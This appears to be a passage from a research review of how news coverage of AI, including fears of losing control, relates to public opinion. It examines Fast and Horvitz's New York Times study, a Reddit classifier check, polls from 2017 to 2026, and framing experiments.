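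Zai and colleagues coded euphoric and apocalyptic views of AI as two sides of one frame and recorded who expressed them. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric, while campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science leaned towards the apocalyptic. But hope and fear can't be traced simply to industry and its critics, because journalists supplied almost 63% of all frames themselves, without attributing them to anyone else, and executives can also spread alarm. A *Wall Street Journal* headline in Xian and colleagues' collection, about how worried people should be about AI's threat to humanity, includes the words "Even Tech Leaders Can't Agree".

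After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the amount of AI coverage changed more clearly than its tone. Sanguinetti and Palomo collected headlines from five national and five regional newspapers in Europe and the United States, and found 273 from the six months before the launch and 1,409 from the six months after. The share of positive headlines fell and the share of negative ones rose, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

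Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety", which they define as the portrayal of AI as alien, autonomous and beyond human understanding. The index combines nine features of a headline, such as whether AI is the one acting, whether AI does something human, whether the headline contains a question and whether it mentions a danger. The index rose by 11% overall, with a 7% fall in national newspapers and a 61% rise in regional ones. *The Times* had the third-highest score over the year, behind the *Manchester Evening News* and *The Guardian*.

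The regional increase is probably exaggerated. Before ChatGPT, the Spanish newspaper *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of all, published 79 of about 100 regional headlines, a total inferred from the growth rates. Its share then fell to about a third because the other regional papers had begun to cover AI in earnest, so the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its tone. The index is also a weak guide to whether headlines suggest that AI could escape human control. That is one of its ingredients, but a headline can also score higher for being easy to read or for using the word "you".

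Coverage in this period did include fears about humanity's future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the Times, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. In all three, writers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its course as uncertain. The university's account doesn't mention Fast and Horvitz or give any counts, so it can't be used to check whether coverage rose or how hope and fear were balanced. But it does show that existential comparisons also appeared outside the Times and the American press.

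## Whether newspaper coverage can stand for public opinion

The 2017 study's title refers to public perception, but the study measured coverage in the Times. Even if every American newspaper had covered AI as the Times did, that coverage might not reflect what people thought. Fast and Horvitz tested the link between coverage and opinion once, by checking whether one of their trends also appeared on Reddit, a large online discussion site.

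### The check on Reddit

Fast and Horvitz chose one trend, the growing fear of losing control of AI. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the paragraphs their workers had labelled. The classifier scores each word in a passage by how often it appears there, giving less weight to words that are common across all passages. A statistical method called logistic regression then combines the scores into a probability that the passage expresses the fear. Fast and Horvitz counted a post only if the probability reached 90%, which keeps out doubtful cases but misses people who express the fear less plainly.

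Fast and Horvitz compared the classifier's results with correct labels for a sample of 100 Reddit posts and found a precision of 0.8, so about one in five of the posts it flagged did not express fear of losing control. They then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The share expressing this fear rose, as it had in the Times over the same years. They reasonably call this "some evidence" that their findings hold outside the newspaper, since it makes it less likely that the increase was due only to the choices of the Times's editors.

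The classifier had few examples to learn from, since mentions of loss of control are rare in the Times data, and some are probably mislabelled. The paper gives no recall for Reddit, so nobody knows how many fearful posts the classifier missed or whether that number changed. If Reddit users began quoting the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, a classifier trained on newspaper prose would detect more posts even if no more people were afraid. Some posts may also have been reactions to news articles, in which case Reddit partly reflected press coverage.

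The check against Reddit posts covers one of seven concerns and does not test the finding that optimism outweighed pessimism. People who posted about AI on Reddit had chosen to discuss it, so they are a poor sample of the public. The check also begins in 2010, long after the decades for which newspaper coverage matters most as a proxy for public opinion.

### How survey researchers use the study

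Survey researchers can ask people what they think, so they need newspaper coverage less as a proxy for public opinion. Those who cite the study mostly treat it as evidence about the media.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. They correctly cite Fast and Horvitz as finding that coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though they call the method "sentiment analysis", a label that Fast and Horvitz rejected. They set this finding beside a British survey in which most of eight common stories about what AI might bring caused more concern than excitement. They therefore treat press coverage and public feeling as different things that may be opposed, and call for research to measure how the two are related.

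More than three years later, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) could still find no study that tracked coverage of AI and related it to changes in what the public thought. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, they accurately cite Fast and Horvitz for growing, mostly optimistic coverage and the emergence of more critical views. They say that such work offers insight into the media environment, which "likely contributes to public opinion".

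Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the study's findings on coverage correctly, except that they describe the rise in articles as growing "public interest". They also cite the study for the claim that people often have inflated expectations of AI, partly because of optimistic portrayals in news and entertainment. The study does not support this, because Fast and Horvitz did not measure anyone's expectations or analyse films or television programmes. They do warn about inflated hopes, but as one of their reasons for doing the study rather than as a result.

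The survey by Brauner and colleagues also raises a problem for the study's measure of optimism. They asked 1,100 people in Germany to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments in AI over the next decade. People thought many of the developments likely but often rated them as risky and of little benefit. How likely a development seemed had no significant relation to how much people valued it. People can therefore expect a great deal from AI without welcoming it. Fast and Horvitz give enthusiastic reporting on technical breakthroughs as an example of optimism, but some readers may believe such a story and still dislike where the technology is going.

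Two of the best-known works on American opinion of AI do not cite the study. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults and has a chapter on how attitudes have changed over time. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) is a handbook chapter. Neither explains the omission, but both had polls to draw on, some going back well before 2016.

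### Coverage and polls around 2017

Fast and Horvitz write that polls support their findings by showing more optimism than pessimism, "but increasing existential fear and worry about jobs". They cite two polls, from 2015 and 2016, but say in the same sentence that such polls were "not conducted over time". Showing that fear is increasing takes comparable polls from at least two dates, so these polls could support the claim about optimism but not the claim about growing fear.

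Poll results from the next two years vary widely depending on the question. Zhang and Dafoe report results from the polling company Morning Consult, from Northeastern University and Gallup, and from their own June 2018 survey, in which they also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person.

| Survey of Americans | Subject of the question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
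|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University and Gallup, 2018 | AI's effect on life and work over ten years | 77% | 23% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | Continuing AI research | 51% | 31% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Developing AI | 41% | 22% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Developing high-level machine intelligence | 31% | 27% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity | 26% | 34% |

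The Times printed two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one. The Gallup result is slightly more favourable than that ratio and the last row is unfavourable, so different polls can be used to argue that coverage matched opinion or that it did not. The last three rows come from a single survey of 2,000 people. They were fairly positive about AI in general but much less so about machines that could outperform them, and 12% thought such machines could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

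This resembles the pattern in the Times, where coverage was favourable overall but included fears of losing control. It is the best polling evidence for the proxy, but it comes from a single point in time, two years after the study's data end, so it cannot show that opinion and coverage had moved together over the previous thirty years.

A 2017 Pew Research Center survey, *Automation in Everyday Life*, found more worry than enthusiasm about machines doing human jobs. This does not necessarily contradict the study, because Pew asked about one of AI's less popular effects, while the study's optimism scale covered AI's future as a whole. The study's indicators for work are a better comparison, and they too had become more negative by 2016. The survey also took place a year after the study's data end, when news about AI was changing quickly.

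The 2018 survey is also relevant to Fast's argument, in a blog post, that the public had become more worried about AI than experts were. Zhang and Dafoe compared their respondents with AI researchers who had answered similar questions in 2016. On a scale from −2 (worst) to 2 (best), the public rated the expected outcome of high-level machine intelligence at −0.17 on average, while the researchers rated it at 0.08. The public also expected the technology to arrive decades sooner. These results fit the gap Fast described, but a single comparison cannot show whether it was growing.

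Polls have weaknesses too. Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that only 11% offered "I don't know" as an answer. Without that option, people may invent an opinion. Ipsos regularly asks the British public about a politician who does not exist, and in 2022, 12% claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about this person. A newspaper archive avoids this problem because journalists did not write the articles in answer to a pollster's question.

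### Older polls on automation

Fast and Horvitz described polls on "topics relevant to AI" as recent and not repeated, but this was wrong for jobs, one of the subjects they studied. According to Zhang and Dafoe, survey questions about workplace automation go back to the 1950s. In eight surveys between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans whether they agreed that computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they would eliminate. Most of that period falls within the thirty years the study covers.

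Zhang and Dafoe asked the question again in 2018, with "automation and AI" in place of "computers and factory automation". About half of Americans disagreed with the statement, about the same share as in the earlier surveys. The share who agreed had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, and the share who did not know had risen by 18.

These results only partly match the trends in the Times. Hope about work declined in both, although the newspaper indicator was about easier work and the poll was about the number of jobs. But worry about lost jobs rose sharply in the Times, while the share of Americans who doubted that automation would create more jobs than it destroyed hardly changed. This is probably because a poll measures how many people hold a belief, while a count of articles measures how often it gets into print. About half of Americans had this doubt long before the Times wrote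 much about AI and jobs, so the increase in coverage could mean that an old worry had become news.

The comparison is rough because the 2018 question named a different technology and was asked online, whereas the National Science Foundation had interviewed people by telephone. Some research has found that online surveys produce more "don't know" answers. The last two surveys are also fifteen years apart, and AI coverage began to grow during that gap. Still, this is the longest series of American poll answers that anyone has compared with the subjects in the study, and it does not support the inference that more worry in newspaper coverage means more people are worried.

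### Opinion and headlines in the 2020s

Recent polls are more negative than most of those from 2017 and 2018. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

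In *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, positive headlines from 2024 and 2025 clearly outnumbered negative ones, the opposite of the balance of opinion in the polls. This is not a strict test, because the headlines are older than the polls and most were neutral. Still, using the balance of positive and negative headlines to estimate public opinion would probably have given the wrong direction.

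### Reflecting opinion, shaping it, or neither

The study's title is accurate only if newspaper coverage reflects what people think. It is a separate claim that coverage shapes what people think, and a more modest one that it shows only what editors chose to publish. A resemblance between coverage and opinion, such as the one on Reddit, cannot settle which claim is right, because journalists may follow their readers, readers may follow journalists, or both may react to the same event, such as a warning from a famous physicist.

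Dreksler and colleagues cite studies in which media coverage correlated with public perceptions of nuclear power and biotechnology, and surveys in which people's views of AI were related to the media they consumed. These results make it reasonable to expect a connection between coverage of AI and public opinion, but correlations do not show which influences the other, and people may choose media that suit the views they already have.

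Experiments can test whether coverage changes minds, because the researcher decides who reads what. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) first examined 64 stories from three newspapers and a cable news network. The two most common frames were "social progress" and "Pandora's box", which presents science as running out of control. Obozintsev then gave students an article that used one of these frames, both or neither, and asked about their emotions and their opinions of AI.

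The article with both frames produced stronger positive emotions, but Obozintsev found no other discernible effect on the students' emotions, perceptions or opinions. Students were not measurably more worried after reading about runaway technology, or more favourable after reading about progress. Because the experiment tested several outcomes, the one effect it found could be due to chance.

If the result is real, it is harder to infer opinion from the study's indicators, because more articles that mention a fear do not necessarily mean more frightened readers. The article with both frames was the one that left students feeling better about AI, but it would probably have counted towards loss of control, since one paragraph was enough.

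The experiment is weak evidence against a long-term effect, since students at one university read one article each, and years of similar stories may have an effect that a single article does not. Other experiments have had mixed results. Zhang describes one in which American workers read news articles about the threat of automation to jobs, including their own, and did not become more supportive of a larger welfare state or a universal basic income. In another, information about automation increased support for a basic income among low-skilled workers. Americans also became more willing to support the development of autonomous weapons when researchers told them that the weapons would protect US troops. But these experiments measured opinions about specific policies, not optimism or fear in general.

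People also learn about AI from sources other than newspapers. According to Zhang, the most common sources in the eight-country survey by Kelley and colleagues were social media, television reports, and films or television shows. When Obozintsev let students answer in their own words, the results suggested that their understanding of AI was based partly on threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment. If public fear of losing control of AI grew after 2009, films may have contributed as much as the Times did.

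The study's data directly support only the claim that coverage shows what editors published, which needs no such evidence. That claim also fits Barakat's finding that most of the people quoted in Times articles on AI worked in the technology industry. These people can influence public opinion with their views, but they are not a sample of the public.

### Asking people every day

The obvious alternative to a proxy such as newspaper coverage is to ask people the same question repeatedly. Fast and Horvitz complained that such polls were scarce. Dreksler and colleagues found that most countries, including the United States, still lacked high-quality surveys of this kind in 2025, so the complaint still partly applied.

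For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) built an automated survey that has recruited 11 American adults a day since 18 April 2024 and asked how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, it had collected answers from 8,551 people. At 30 cents each plus fees, the answers cost roughly $3,400, slightly less than Fast and Horvitz paid their workers.

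On a scale from −3 to 3, support averaged 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates and 0.46 in the last 30. Support seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then fallen, though Jones calls the analysis behind this date speculative. The average was still slightly positive when the series ended. This does not conflict with the AP-NORC result, since people can support further development and still think it is happening too fast.

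The daily answers also show things that a single newspaper could not. From December 2024, Republicans were on average more supportive than Democrats. Respondents could explain their choice in their own words, and some raised subjects that had not appeared in earlier work, such as AI's use of electricity and water or its value as a companion. The study used a fixed list of hopes and concerns, so it could not record new ones.

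Researchers could use the series to compare news coverage with public opinion, a comparison that Dreksler and colleagues could not find. GDELT, the news database that the AI Index used in 2019, also publishes daily data. Changes in the news should tend to come before changes in support if coverage shapes opinion, and after them if it reflects opinion. The survey has only 11 respondents a day, so it would show large or lasting changes but not the effect of one day's headlines.

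The respondents come from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and Jones acknowledges that they are not a perfectly representative sample of American adults. The survey is a good replacement for the study's measure of optimism, but it has no separate question about losing control of AI. It also cannot show what people thought in 1986. Jones began an earlier weekly version in 2020, four years after the study's data end, so the two records do not overlap.
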